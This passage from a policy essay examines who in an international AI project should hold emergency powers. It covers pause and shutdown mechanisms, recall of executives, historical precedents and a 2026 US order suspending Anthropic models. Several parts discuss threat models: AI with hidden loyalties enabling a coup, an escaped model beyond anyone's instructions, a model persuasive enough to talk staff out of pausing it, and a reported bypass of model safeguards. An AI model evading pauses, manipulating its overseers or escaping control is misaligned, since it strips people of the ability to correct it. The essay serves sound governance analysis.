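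Under Bostrom's scheme, a government would withdraw its consent by staying silent, whereas NATO treats silence as consent. If governments had to send the centers a message every day, a dangerous model could keep running for up to a day after six governments had turned against it. Hourly messages would shorten the delay, but governments would have to automate them, and a communications failure in six capitals could then shut down the project by accident. Bostrom meant the scheme to protect investors' rights, which it could still do with a day's delay.

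Split weights would do little against a theft in progress. A model must be in usable form on the chips that run it, so a thief could copy it from there without touching the encrypted parts. Split weights would be more useful after a shutdown, because if the operators wiped the working copy, restarting the model would take the consent of six of the nine founders. If each government again replies after six hours on average and all nine are willing, the sixth would agree after about 6 hours. If only six are willing, the last of them would agree after about 15 hours. That delay is welcome if the model is dangerous, but not if hospitals need it back.

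The treaty text in the appendix, which Forethought presents as a fuller version of its proposal, contains neither the switches nor the split weights. Governments that signed it as written would give the United States a majority without either of the devices meant to restrain it.

### A pause that any engineer can start

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the power to stop a training run to the people most likely to notice a problem. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could have the run halted if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. They would need only a senior colleague on duty to carry out the instruction. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk people out of pausing it.

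A longer pause would need more senior approval. The staff might have to send a written justification to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The President could also order a pause, for example if a foreign government had threatened to attack.

At Toyota, anyone on the production line can pull a cord that stops it. If an AI project gave its staff a similar power, a saboteur could use it too. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause and someone else would quickly review the request. In an international project, members might suspect one another's engineers of stopping a run on orders from their home governments. Still, a one-hour pause sets the project back very little, and anyone who wanted a longer one would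 have to persuade someone more senior.

The alarm also has to reach top decision-makers quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence that began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, and the State Department now runs drills that aim for under ten minutes. CRITIC messages travel within one government, while a similar system for 32 countries would need each country to keep someone on duty with the authority to read them.

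Restarting would be much harder than stopping. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe to continue. The board would consist of civilian technical experts with legal authority from Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a simple majority for less risky, reversible decisions and a supermajority for consequential, possibly irreversible ones, such as resuming training after a pause or letting staff use a new model internally. The board would judge only technical safety, and the wider government would keep control of decisions about negotiating with rivals.

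The rules conflict if the board is divided. If three of five members want to resume, they fall short of a two-thirds supermajority, for example, so the run should stay paused. But the staff also need senior approval to extend a pause, and two members might not be enough to give it. The proposal gives the board the final decision but has no rule for what happens if the board cannot agree. At CERN, whether LEP stayed off depended on the answer to that question.

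Hastings-Woodhouse and Forethought also disagree about whether anyone should be able to shut down a data center remotely. For security, Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the centers from all outside networks. That rules out a remote switch, so even the President would have to act through the person on duty. Forethought's switches and Bostrom's messages both seem to need some outside connection, which might be very narrow but would give attackers another way in. Without one, foreign governments would have to rely on a person inside the building, who might well be an American at an American site.

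Bostrom argues that the faster AI develops, the more the outcome will depend on the judgment of the few people in key positions, much as a military campaign depends on its field commanders. An international project would first have to agree on who those people are. A national project avoids this, the hardest part of the problem, because the country's President answers to one electorate and can order a halt without asking anyone.

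### Powers and gaps in the three drafts

None of the drafts clearly gives an international official the power to isolate a running model, although that decision has the shortest deadline.

| Power | Trigger | Duration | Review | Recall | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: Director-General changes a limit | Inaction poses a security risk | 30 days | The US and China must both approve an extension; either can probably veto earlier | Apparently needs both | Could loosen limits; no bar on repeating a change |
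| MIRI draft: technical body pauses training | Worrisome capabilities or behavior | Until the body lifts it | None scheduled; either member can probably veto | Apparently needs both | No means of enforcement; a way around the 30-day rule |
| MIRI draft: one state attacks a project | Credible evidence of work on superintelligence | Until the threat ends | By the council, afterward | Does not apply | The US or China could block a finding against itself |
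| Intelsat for AGI: ordinary decisions, including pauses | None required | No limit | By the board, where the US has a majority | No executive named | Contractors' emergency powers undefined |
| Intelsat for AGI: a founder uses a shut-off switch | Not specified | Not specified | None | Not specified | Unclear whether one founder is enough and who restarts; missing from the treaty text |
| US project: staff halt a run | Suspected extreme and imminent risk | Short, unless senior officials extend it | Compliance and risk teams within about an hour, the board within several more | Not specified | No rule for a divided board |
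| US project: President halts a run | None required | Not specified | Board decides on resuming | Not specified | No equivalent in a project with several governments |

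## How members lose control of a delegated power, and how they keep it

Members that delegate an emergency power need a way to take it back. Of the three drafts, only MIRI's provides for removing an international executive, and the United States and China would apparently both have to agree. Members can also lose control of the power long before anyone proposes removing the executive.

### Principals and agents

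Political scientists study this problem with principal-agent theory, borrowed largely from economics. A principal, such as a company's shareholders, gives an agent, such as a manager, authority to act on the principal's behalf. In an AI project, the council would be the principal and the executive its agent.

*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) applies principal-agent theory to international organizations. It defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principal can revoke. By that definition, members who cannot take a power back have ceded it rather than delegated it.

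The executive usually knows more than the members about the emergency and what the staff are doing, and may want something different. Hawkins and colleagues call an agent's unwanted independent action "slack". It includes shirking, when the agent makes too little effort, and slippage, when the agent shifts policy toward its own preferences. WHO's slow declaration in 2014 had the effect of shirking, though Chan's staff were not idle and were worried about offending governments. Admiral Felt came closer to slippage when he reportedly passed nuclear authority to his subordinates.

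The theory also distinguishes discretion from autonomy, which a treaty's drafters could easily confuse. Discretion is the freedom a council grants when it sets a goal and lets the executive choose the means. Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains once the council's controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit, but the United States and other governments pressed them so constantly for results that they had little autonomy. A broadly worded emergency power that members watch closely can therefore be safer than a narrow one that nobody checks.

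Monitoring an agent takes money and staff time even when the agent is honest. Hawkins and colleagues count this burden and the harm from slack as losses from delegating. They conclude that international agents are not inherently harder to control than domestic ones. They also expect states to delegate less when their preferences differ. If a divided council does delegate, its members may disagree about whether the executive has done anything wrong.

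### Four ways to lose control

If the executive gains a power by declaring an emergency, it can decide when to have that power. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's *WHO decides on the exception?* describes an "emergency trap", in which an organization that already has emergency powers can more easily treat the next problem as an emergency too. Chan's delay in declaring an emergency shows that this doesn't always happen, since a declaration can have bad consequences for the person who makes it. The NRC's chairman came closer to the pattern when he used powers written with American plants in mind during a disaster in Japan.

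The executive also controls much of the information members use to judge an emergency, because its own staff write the reports. An AI project would make members more dependent on the executive, since few ministers could read a data center's access logs and somebody would have to interpret them. If the project's own AI interpreted them, the executive would probably have chosen the model and its instructions.

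Temporary powers can last because they are easy to renew. WHO's Director-General renews recommendations without a vote of the members, and the head of MIRI's technical body could impose the same 30-day change again on day 31. The executive may be acting in good faith, because the danger may still be real at each renewal. Much depends on whether the council must vote to end the power or to renew it. In a 32-member council that needs a two-thirds majority, or 22 votes, for either decision, 11 members can block it. They can therefore keep the power in force if it lasts until revoked, or end it if it lapses unless renewed.

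Finally, the executive can take actions that the council cannot undo, as the EU's bank board did when it sold Banco Popular. The executive of an AI project could publish a secret, accuse a government of theft or finish training a new model before the members voted.

### The Congo in 1960

The United Nations had a long dispute over a delegated power after the Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. The Congolese army mutinied, Belgium sent in troops, and the province of Katanga declared that it was seceding. On 13 July Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld asked the Security Council, which then had 11 members, five of them with a veto, to meet urgently. It met that night and voted eight to none, with three abstentions, to authorize him to give the Congolese government military assistance. According to the United Nations' *Questions Relating to the Situation in the Republic of the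 Congo (Leopoldville)*, he had more than 11,000 troops by the end of the month.

The members could agree so quickly because they left the hard questions open. They gave Hammarskjöld a one-paragraph mandate to take "the necessary steps" in consultation with the government. The following year, in his lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961), Hammarskjöld described such mandates as "expressing the bare minimum of agreement attainable".

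The first big dispute was over Katanga. Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba wanted the UN force to help him subdue it. Hammarskjöld refused, because the Security Council had resolved on 9 August that the force would not influence any internal conflict. He told the Congolese that he would not negotiate his reading of this clause, but that they could contest it before the Council. On 21 August he told the Council that his reading needed no confirmation and that members who disagreed could propose a different one. The Soviet Union argued in the debate that the reading had no legal force until the Council approved it. Each side wanted the other to have to win a Council vote. The Soviet Union also proposed a group of national representatives to work alongside Hammarskjöld, but dropped the idea because most members would not support it.

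On 5 September President Joseph Kasa-Vubu dismissed Lumumba, and Lumumba declared that Kasa-Vubu was no longer president. That night UN officials closed the major airports to all traffic but their own, to stop rival army units from moving, and the next day they shut the capital's radio station. The Security Council did not meet until 9 September. The UN reopened the radio station on 12 September and reopened the airports to peaceful traffic around the same time. On 14 September the army's chief of staff announced that the army was taking power.

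Lumumba called the closures flagrant interference, while Hammarskjöld maintained that his officials had been impartial. The measures lasted about a week and were easy to reverse. But two rival governments were competing for control of the country during that week, and a later vote in New York could not undo any effect the closures had on that contest. No one can know whether keeping the airports open would have changed the result.

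The Security Council voted on 16 September, with these results:

| Proposal | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Hammarskjöld to stop interfering, leave the airports and replace the force's command | 2 for, 7 against, 2 abstaining | Rejected |
| Urge him to keep carrying out the earlier resolutions | 8 for, 2 against, 1 abstaining | Vetoed by the Soviet Union |
| Call an emergency session of the General Assembly | 8 for, 2 against, 1 abstaining | Adopted |

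The Security Council could neither correct Hammarskjöld nor endorse him, and the Soviet veto could block new instructions but not withdraw existing ones, so the July mandate remained in force. Four days later the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, backed him by 70 votes to none, with 11 abstentions.

Hammarskjöld did not think he had seized this power. In the lecture he said that members often knew in advance that they could not agree on a specific case, and so left him to settle it "on his own risk". He could have refused to act until they decided, but he thought that would abandon a mandate they had properly adopted. To reduce his reliance on his own judgment, he consulted ambassadors in private and set up a committee of 15 countries that could advise him but not overrule him. Its members included Ghana and Guinea, which criticized the operation in public.

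### The Soviet demand for three executives

On 3 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked the General Assembly to replace the Secretary-General with three people, one each for the Western, socialist and neutral states. The United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960) records his argument that no single person could be impartial among the three groups. If the UN ever commanded international armed forces, he said, the fate of millions would depend on one official's conscience. He argued that three executives would not be paralyzed, because they would have to take every group's interests into account. According to a press report, *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped*, each of the three would have had a veto.

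Khrushchev also told Hammarskjöld to resign. Hammarskjöld answered, "I shall remain in my post", and said that the smaller states needed the UN more than the great powers did. The Soviet Union had no way to remove him. Press (1961), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that there was no provision for dismissing a Secretary-General, and that a three-person executive would have required amending the UN Charter.

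The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for the operation. The United Nations' *U Thant*, a chapter on Hammarskjöld's successor, puts the operation's cost at $66 million over six months of 1960, when the Secretariat's whole budget was under $70 million, and $120 million in 1961. The refusal caused financial turmoil at the UN, but the operation continued.

According to Time's *The Three Horses*, Khrushchev called the three-person plan "not negotiable" when he met President Kennedy in Vienna. Soviet diplomats proposed similar arrangements elsewhere, including in the nuclear test ban talks. After Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, the Soviets gave up the plan and accepted a single successor. They still wanted the new Secretary-General to consult three assistants on every issue, which Time called "a vestigial veto".

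Khrushchev was right to object that a vague mandate had left one official, whom nobody could dismiss, to settle questions on which the members were deadlocked. But his remedy would have moved the deadlock into the executive. If the head of an AI project needed two colleagues' consent to isolate a model within the hour, and one refused or was asleep, the model would stay connected.

The case is also a limited precedent, because Hammarskjöld's soldiers belonged to governments that could call them home. He depended on those governments every day, however vague the mandate was. An executive that relied mainly on AI models might depend on far fewer people.

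### When emergency powers become permanent

The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen has studied what happens to an organization's emergency powers after the emergency. His book covers six cases, two each from the UN Security Council, WHO and the European Union. He calls the outcome a ratchet when the new powers become normal, and a rollback when opponents restrict them. His summary on the website E-International Relations, *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, gives the outcomes of four cases.

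| Emergency | What the organization did | What happened to the power |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism after September 2001 | The Security Council imposed general legal duties on every state | Ratchet: it did so again in 2004 |
| Terrorism after September 2001 | The Security Council blacklisted suspects, who had no legal remedy | Rollback: it accepted limits after European court rulings that began in 2008 |
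| SARS, a respiratory disease, in 2003 | WHO took exceptional measures and assumed new authority | Ratchet: members made many of the new powers permanent |
| Swine flu in 2009 | WHO declared a pandemic and took emergency measures | Rollback: members put new restrictions on WHO |

Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the difference to which side argues more convincingly about whether the powers are proportionate. Supporters have to show that the danger is still serious and that the measures work, while opponents have to show that the measures do too much harm. The two Security Council cases are useful to compare because the United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers. The Council's laws mainly restricted governments, and in 2004 the fear that terrorists might get weapons of mass destruction was still strong. Supporters could dismiss objections based on the UN Charter as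 "legal niceties". The Council's blacklists, however, took away the rights of individuals, and public fear had faded by the time the dispute peaked, between 2006 and 2012.

This explanation risks being circular, since the easiest way to tell that an argument was convincing is that it won. Kreuder-Sonnen tries to avoid this by looking at outside conditions, such as how afraid people were and whose rights were at stake, but with only six cases, other explanations remain possible. In a review of the book, *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, Vabulas (2020) suggests that some ratchets may simply be reforms that the emergency showed to be necessary. That is plausible for SARS, where the reform produced the regulations under which Tedros declared the Ebola emergency in 2026. Few people would now want WHO to do without them. Vabulas also thinks that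 the consent of the most powerful states may matter more than anyone's arguments, and that a series of small extensions could escape notice where one large one would not.

Monika Heupel, another political scientist, adds that an organization can make a new power seem normal without winning an argument. In *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), she describes how a committee carried out the Security Council's 2004 resolution. The committee asked states for the same kind of reports they already wrote for other bodies, and put them in touch with organizations that could help them comply. It did not punish states that failed to comply, so they had little reason to protest. But the acceptance had limits, and by 2021 the Security Council had used this power on only three subjects.

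The organizations in these cases mostly took new powers during a crisis, without being granted them in advance. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) describes them as "bending the limits of their competence". A power that members had defined beforehand, with an end date, might be easier to contain. But if the paper's explanation is right, an AI project would tend toward the ratchet. Fear of AI is unlikely to fade during a takeoff, and an order to stop a training run mostly burdens companies and governments, so there would be no blacklisted individual for the public to sympathize with.

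### What each safeguard prevents, and how fast

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | How soon it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A temporary power that continues because nobody acts | On the date, such as after 30 days or three months | Does nothing before then |
| Reporting deadline | Secret use of the power | Within a day, as at the NRC | The executive writes the report |
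| Independent inspectors | False or incomplete reports | Minutes if they are already inside; up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Need full access and the skill to use it |
| Budget control | A long and expensive operation | Months | The executive can spend what is already there |
| Recall | Further misuse by the same person | Hours to weeks | Needs enough votes, and people who will carry it out |
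| Court review | An unlawful power becoming routine | Years | Often too late for the case itself |

An expiry date gives power to whoever can block a renewal. If Hammarskjöld's July mandate had lasted 60 days, it would have run out on 12 September, a week after the Congo's government split in two. The Soviet Union could then have vetoed a renewal, leaving thousands of UN troops in the country without a legal basis unless the General Assembly stepped in. Whether that would have been a useful check or a disaster depends on one's view of the operation. An expiry date works best when the power can lapse safely and no single member can block its renewal.

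The other safeguards depend on members learning of a problem early. As an illustration, suppose an executive misuses a power and the members hear of it a day later, take two days to meet and vote, and need another day to install a successor. Recall then ends the misuse after four days. If members learn nothing until a 30-day power expires, the misuse can last all 30 days. Inspectors who notice within an hour shorten the first case to about three days, most of which the council spends meeting and voting. A reporting deadline and a team of inspectors also work better together than either alone, because the report gives the inspectors specific claims to check.

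Withholding money is a slow way for members to control an executive, and it can harm more than the activity they object to. When two permanent members of the Security Council stopped paying for the UN operation in the Congo, the whole UN suffered. Members of an AI project would have even less leverage, because they would already have paid for the chips and buildings. If the project sold AI services, its executive might also have income that the members did not vote on.

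Courts have been slower still. The first ruling against the EU measures implementing the UN blacklists came about seven years after the attacks of 2001. Investors in Banco Popular waited about five years for a first ruling and seven for one from the Court of Justice. These rulings all came too late to stop anything in the first week. But the blacklist case shows that a court outside an organization can restrain it by striking down the measures that carry out its decisions. The prospect of such a ruling deters an executive who expects to need the members' cooperation for years, but not one who expects to be beyond their reach by the time a court rules.

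### An executive the council cannot remove

Recall works because people obey it. If CERN's Council dismissed a Director-General, the staff would stop following that person's instructions, the bank would stop accepting their signature, and the guards would take back their pass. An executive who refused to leave would need many others to disobey the Council too.

Advanced AI could weaken that check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI able to do their work would make this cooperation unnecessary. It identifies three main dangers: an institution's leaders might build AI systems that are openly loyal to them, somebody might hide a loyalty in a system that others trust, or a few people might have sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

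All three could arise in an international project. Suppose the executive's models run the data centers, guard the networks and write the reports that members read. A recall order would then have to take effect through systems that follow the dismissed executive's instructions. The executive could also use the models to find out which governments planned to vote for recall and what might change their minds. A hidden loyalty would be the hardest to deal with, since the council might install a successor and wrongly believe it had regained control.

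Whether this could happen within a delegated period depends on which models the executive has at the start. The largest training runs take months, so an executive with a 30-day power could not normally train a new frontier model from scratch. But if the project already had an unreleased model far ahead of everyone else's, 30 days would be ample time to copy it, give it new credentials or change whose orders it follows. In a faster takeoff, the project's lead over everyone else could also grow during the month.

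Recall works only if the council can complete it before the executive becomes able to ignore it. In the illustration above, the executive must still be removable on day four. Nobody knows how long an executive would need to reach that point, and no official has ever been in this position. The systems of late 2026 still fail at much ordinary professional work without supervision, so an executive who tried to replace the staff with them would probably fail. The project is meant to go far beyond those systems, so its members cannot assume that this limit will last.

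The members would still have some physical advantages. The government that hosts a data center can cut its electricity or send in the police, however capable the model inside is. That helps only if the model has no copy elsewhere and the host is willing to enforce the recall. If the executive had acted on the host's behalf, the members would be asking that government to enforce a decision against itself. Safeguards that members set up beforehand, such as split weights or inspectors with their own access to the machines, depend less on the host's willingness to act.

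Recall would also be useless if the executive had already lost control of the model, because dismissing the executive would not change the system, which might no longer be following anyone's instructions. The council would then need an executive with enough authority to shut the model down, so weakening the executive to prevent a coup could make a loss of control harder to stop.

### If the council cannot decide

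A supporter of delegation can reply that a council may lose power even if it refuses to delegate it. When members are deadlocked, the machines keep running, and whoever runs them decides what happens next. That might be the engineers on duty, the contractor that employs them or the government on whose territory they work. None of them would necessarily have a mandate, a duty to report or an end date. Hammarskjöld at least had a written resolution that others could hold him to, and he had to defend his reading of it in public.

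The reply is strong for decisions that must be made within minutes or hours. If 32 governments could not agree in time whether to disconnect a model, the engineer who left it connected would in effect have made the decision. A named executive with a narrow power is easier to supervise than an engineer who has access but no instructions.

The case for delegation is weaker for decisions that can wait, because the council has time to break a deadlock, as the UN did when it moved the Congo dispute to the General Assembly. A formal grant of authority also adds to the power that operators already have. An engineer who started a cyberattack on a suspected thief without authority would be breaking the rules, and colleagues could refuse to help. If the council had authorized the executive to order such attacks, those colleagues would be expected to obey.

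## Which decisions to delegate and which to keep in the council

A slow council can do harm by waiting, and an executive with emergency powers can do harm by acting. The founders of an AI project could compare the two harms for each kind of decision. A simple rule is to delegate when

r × (Tc − Te) × L > (pe − pc) × C + A

The left side is the expected loss from waiting for the council. The right side is the expected loss from letting the executive decide, which comes from extra mistakes and abuse.

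| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Chance per hour that the harm happens while nobody acts | 0.1% |
| Tc | Hours the council needs to decide | 24 |
| Te | Hours the executive needs to decide | 1 |
| L | Loss if the harm happens | 100 |
| pe | Chance that the executive acts wrongly | 20% |
| pc | Chance that the council acts wrongly | 5% |
| C | Cost of acting wrongly | 2 for a pause, 100 for a launch |
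| A | Expected cost of the executive abusing the power | 0.5 |

*All figures are illustrative. The costs can be in any unit, provided it is the same one throughout.*

### A pause and a launch

Suppose the executive suspects that a training run is producing a dangerous model and wants to pause it. Waiting another 23 hours for the council adds an expected loss of 0.001 × 23 × 100 = 2.3. If the suspicion is wrong, pausing wastes chip time, a loss of 2. The executive makes this mistake 15 percentage points more often than the council, so delegating adds an expected loss of 0.3 from mistakes. Possible abuse adds another 0.5, for a total of 0.8. Since 2.3 is more than 0.8, the council should delegate the decision.

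Now suppose the executive wants to launch a cyberattack to destroy a copy of a model that it thinks a foreign state has stolen. Attacking the wrong state might start a conflict, which would be a loss of 100. The loss from extra mistakes is now 15 and the total loss from delegating is 15.5, far more than the 2.3 lost by waiting, so the council should keep this decision.

The two cases differ only in how much harm a mistake would do, and the choice between delegating the decision and keeping it in the council changes when that harm passes a value of 12. The other inputs also have thresholds at which the choice changes.

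| Input | Starting value | The council should keep the pause if it is | The council should delegate the launch if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per hour (r) | 0.1% | Below 0.035% | Above about 0.7% |
| Council's time (Tc) | 24 hours | Below 9 hours | Above about 6.5 days |
| Loss if the harm happens (L) | 100 | Below 35 | Above about 670 |
| Executive's error rate (pe) | 20% | Above 95% | Below 6.8% |
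| Council's error rate (pc) | 5% | No value changes the answer | Above 18% |
| Expected cost of abuse (A) | 0.5 | Above 2 | No value changes the answer |

*Each row changes one input and holds the others fixed.*

The executive's judgment hardly matters for the pause. In the earlier example of a monitor that raises 11 alarms, ten of them false, an executive who paused the run at every alarm would be wrong 91% of the time, but delegation would still narrowly pass the test (2.3 against 2.2). Delegating the launch would pass only if the executive were almost as accurate as the council.

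Even a 2% chance of an abuse as harmful as the disaster the pause is meant to prevent would be enough to reverse the case for delegating the pause. An executive could hardly do that much damage with a power that only stops a training run, but could with a vaguer power to "take all necessary measures".

The formula is accurate only when the hourly risk is small, because it assumes that harm builds up evenly with time. At 10% an hour, it gives an added risk of 230% over 23 hours, when the correct figure is 82%. It also leaves out the case where the executive wrongly does nothing. This omission matters if council members stay home because they think someone else is watching. If the council meets anyway, they are no worse off than if they had never delegated.

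A government might also object that the formula adds up all the members' losses without considering who bears them. If a shutdown causes a total loss of 10, all of it in the country whose hospitals use the model, the rule still favors delegation, but that country has a good reason to refuse. The other members could agree beforehand to compensate it.

### Numbers nobody has

Nobody knows the hourly risk from a suspicious training run, because there have been too few incidents to estimate a rate and the models change between incidents. Any guess from 0.01% to 1% an hour would be defensible, and over that range the harm from waiting runs from about 0.2 to about 20. The council should keep both decisions at the low end and delegate both at the high end.

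The error rates are hard to learn even from experience, because when an executive acts, nobody finds out what the council would have decided a day later. The council's advantage may also come mostly from that extra day, when investigators can check the evidence. An executive who waited as long might make no more mistakes than the council.

Founders know much more about the cost of a mistaken pause, since engineers can price idle chips. Founders can also cap that cost by limiting how long a pause lasts. If each day costs 2, a mistaken pause reaches the threshold of 12 after six days. On these figures, a pause ordered by the executive should expire within about six days, which still gives the council several times the 24 hours it needs.

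A pause can be dangerous. It could switch off a model defending the project's own networks, in addition to the risks already described for hospitals and from attackers who trigger shutdowns on purpose. If the project is only slightly ahead of a reckless rival, a long pause might also let the rival overtake it. Each of these risks increases the harm from a mistake, and any of them could push that harm past 12 within a day.

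### What one government did in June 2026

The United States ordered something close to an emergency pause on 12 June 2026, with no council to consult. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon found and reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of the report.

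According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, a letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, and gave no specific details of the danger. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

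The blogger Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. The model stopped responding at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. This is one user's log, and Anthropic may have spent part of the time working out what the letter required. Still, nobody was waiting for a vote, and the shutdown took more than four hours, while an AI project might have to isolate a model within one. Founders who gave their executive the authority to act within an hour would also need to check that the operators could comply that fast and could cut off some users without cutting off all of them.

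The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* also links the decision to lift the controls to the added safeguards.

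It is still unclear whether the order was a mistake. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same software flaws. If that finding is right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government published no evidence against it.

The order also harmed security. More than 100 cybersecurity experts signed a letter calling it dangerous to remove the best defensive tools "without a good reason", according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They partly weakened their own case by also arguing that Mythos was not uniquely good at such work and that many of them used other models. If the substitutes were that good, the order did little harm to defenders, but it also did little to hinder attackers.

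Observers also disagreed about whether the June order was an abuse. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some people in the industry saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, could not tell whether it was an attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its model was. Any estimate of A for an international executive would have to start from cases like this one, in which even well-informed people could not tell whether abuse had occurred.

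Secrecy is a large part of the reason. The government did not publish the order, its grounds or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the Commerce Department most likely used its power to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export license. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. An official apparently applied a power designed for one kind of problem to another, as the NRC's chairman did during the Fukushima disaster. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that by October the administration had not released its later framework for AI models either, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

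Under the rule, the order's length is harder to defend than its speed. If each day of the pause causes a loss of 2, 18 days cause a loss of 36, three times the threshold. A three-day order would have caused a loss of 6, and the government could have renewed it after looking at Anthropic's evidence.

The comparison with an international project fails in one important way, because the order locked out every foreigner, including allies, and their governments had no say. If the country hosting a joint project's data centers did the same, it would shut its partners out of a system they had paid for. A single government can act quickly because it doesn't have to ask the others, but the members of a joint project would want to prevent any one government from acting without the rest.

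### The five urgent decisions

The five decisions described at the start involve at least seven separate choices, because the responses to theft and to a rival each include a defensive step with minor downsides and one with major downsides.

| Decision | Loss from waiting a day | Cost of acting wrongly | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Moderate | Low at first, rising daily | Executive for a few days, then the council |
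| Isolate a model | Very high | Low, unless essential services depend on it | Executive |
| Cut connections during a theft | Nearly total | Low | Executive |
| Accuse or attack the suspected thief | Low once the copy is complete | Very high | Council |
| Disconnect machines under attack | High | Low | Executive |
| Retaliate, or respond to a rival's breakout | Usually low | Very high | Council |
| Start the next stage of development | Low | Very high | Council |

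*The ratings are judgments based on the illustrative deadlines given earlier.*

Whether to delegate the isolation of a model is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Suppose an escaped model has a 10% chance per hour of doing serious harm, and one alarm in 11 is real. The expected harm from waiting for the council is then about 7.5 per alarm. An executive who isolates the model at every alarm will usually be wrong, but delegation still passes the test if the harm from a wrongful isolation is less than about 8. An hour offline would normally do far less harm than that. Taking down a system that runs intensive-care wards might do more, in which case the executive should first spend a few minutes checking the alarm, or move the wards to a backup.

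The formula most clearly favors keeping retaliation in the council, because the executive's error rate is highest in the first hours, when nobody is sure who attacked. The members can use the time before they decide to ask the suspected country. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mentions White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A call might not produce the truth, but it does much less harm than attacking the wrong country.

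A supporter of a faster executive might answer that some attacks continue until somebody strikes back. If disconnecting the machines did not stop the harm, the hourly risk would stay high and the case for delegating a counterattack would be stronger. In the launch example, delegation becomes the better choice at a risk of about 0.7% an hour, which is conceivable during an attack. The members could prepare for this by authorizing the executive to disable only the servers sending the attack. A mistake would then do much less harm than mistakenly attacking a state, though such servers often belong to an innocent third party.

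Whether to delegate the decision to start the next stage of development depends on how much waiting adds to the risk. If a wrongful start would do 100 units of harm, delegation makes sense only when waiting raises the chance of an equally large loss by more than 15.5 percentage points. Two weeks of debate seems unlikely to add that much risk for a project with a three-month lead.

By the same reasoning, the council should decide whether to restart a dangerous run or reconnect an escaped model, except when hospitals need the model and each extra hour offline causes harm.

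### Making the council faster

So far the council has needed 24 hours, but the founders partly determine how long it takes. In the pause example, a council that could decide within nine hours would have no reason to delegate.

Majority voting is the easiest way to shorten the wait for a council decision. Under the earlier assumptions about how fast governments reply, it cuts the wait in a 32-member council from 24 hours to 4.4. The loss from waiting is then 0.34, compared with 0.8 from delegating, so the members could keep the power to pause. They would still be too slow to stop a theft that takes two hours, and outvoted members may refuse to carry out a measure on their own territory.

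On the same assumptions, two members of a three-member standing committee would take five hours to reply, slightly longer than a majority of the full council of 32. The full council benefits from having many members, some of whom will happen to answer quickly. A committee is much faster only if its members are on duty. If they answered within ten minutes on average, two of the three would reply in about eight minutes, which is fast enough for any decision in the table. But the people on duty at three in the morning would probably be junior officials. The council would then be delegating to employees of three governments instead of to one executive whom all the members had chosen, and the other 29 members might well prefer the executive.

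Resident delegates would let every member take part, but they would need instructions written in advance. NATO's ambassadors live near their meeting room, yet in September 2001 their governments needed five and a half hours to consider a text. A government could authorize its delegate to approve any isolation of up to three days if a monitor detects an unapproved transfer from the servers that hold the weights. If 32 such delegates took half an hour on average to reply, a majority would have answered in about 22 minutes and all of them in about two hours. Each government would keep its own vote, which it would lose by delegating the decision to an executive.

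Staffing a post around the clock is expensive because it takes several people, and the governments' instructions may conflict. If each government keeps its instructions secret, nobody knows before the crisis whether a majority exists. The delegates would also need a source of evidence besides the executive's staff. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. In an international project, such evaluators could report directly to the delegates.

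### Deciding before the crisis

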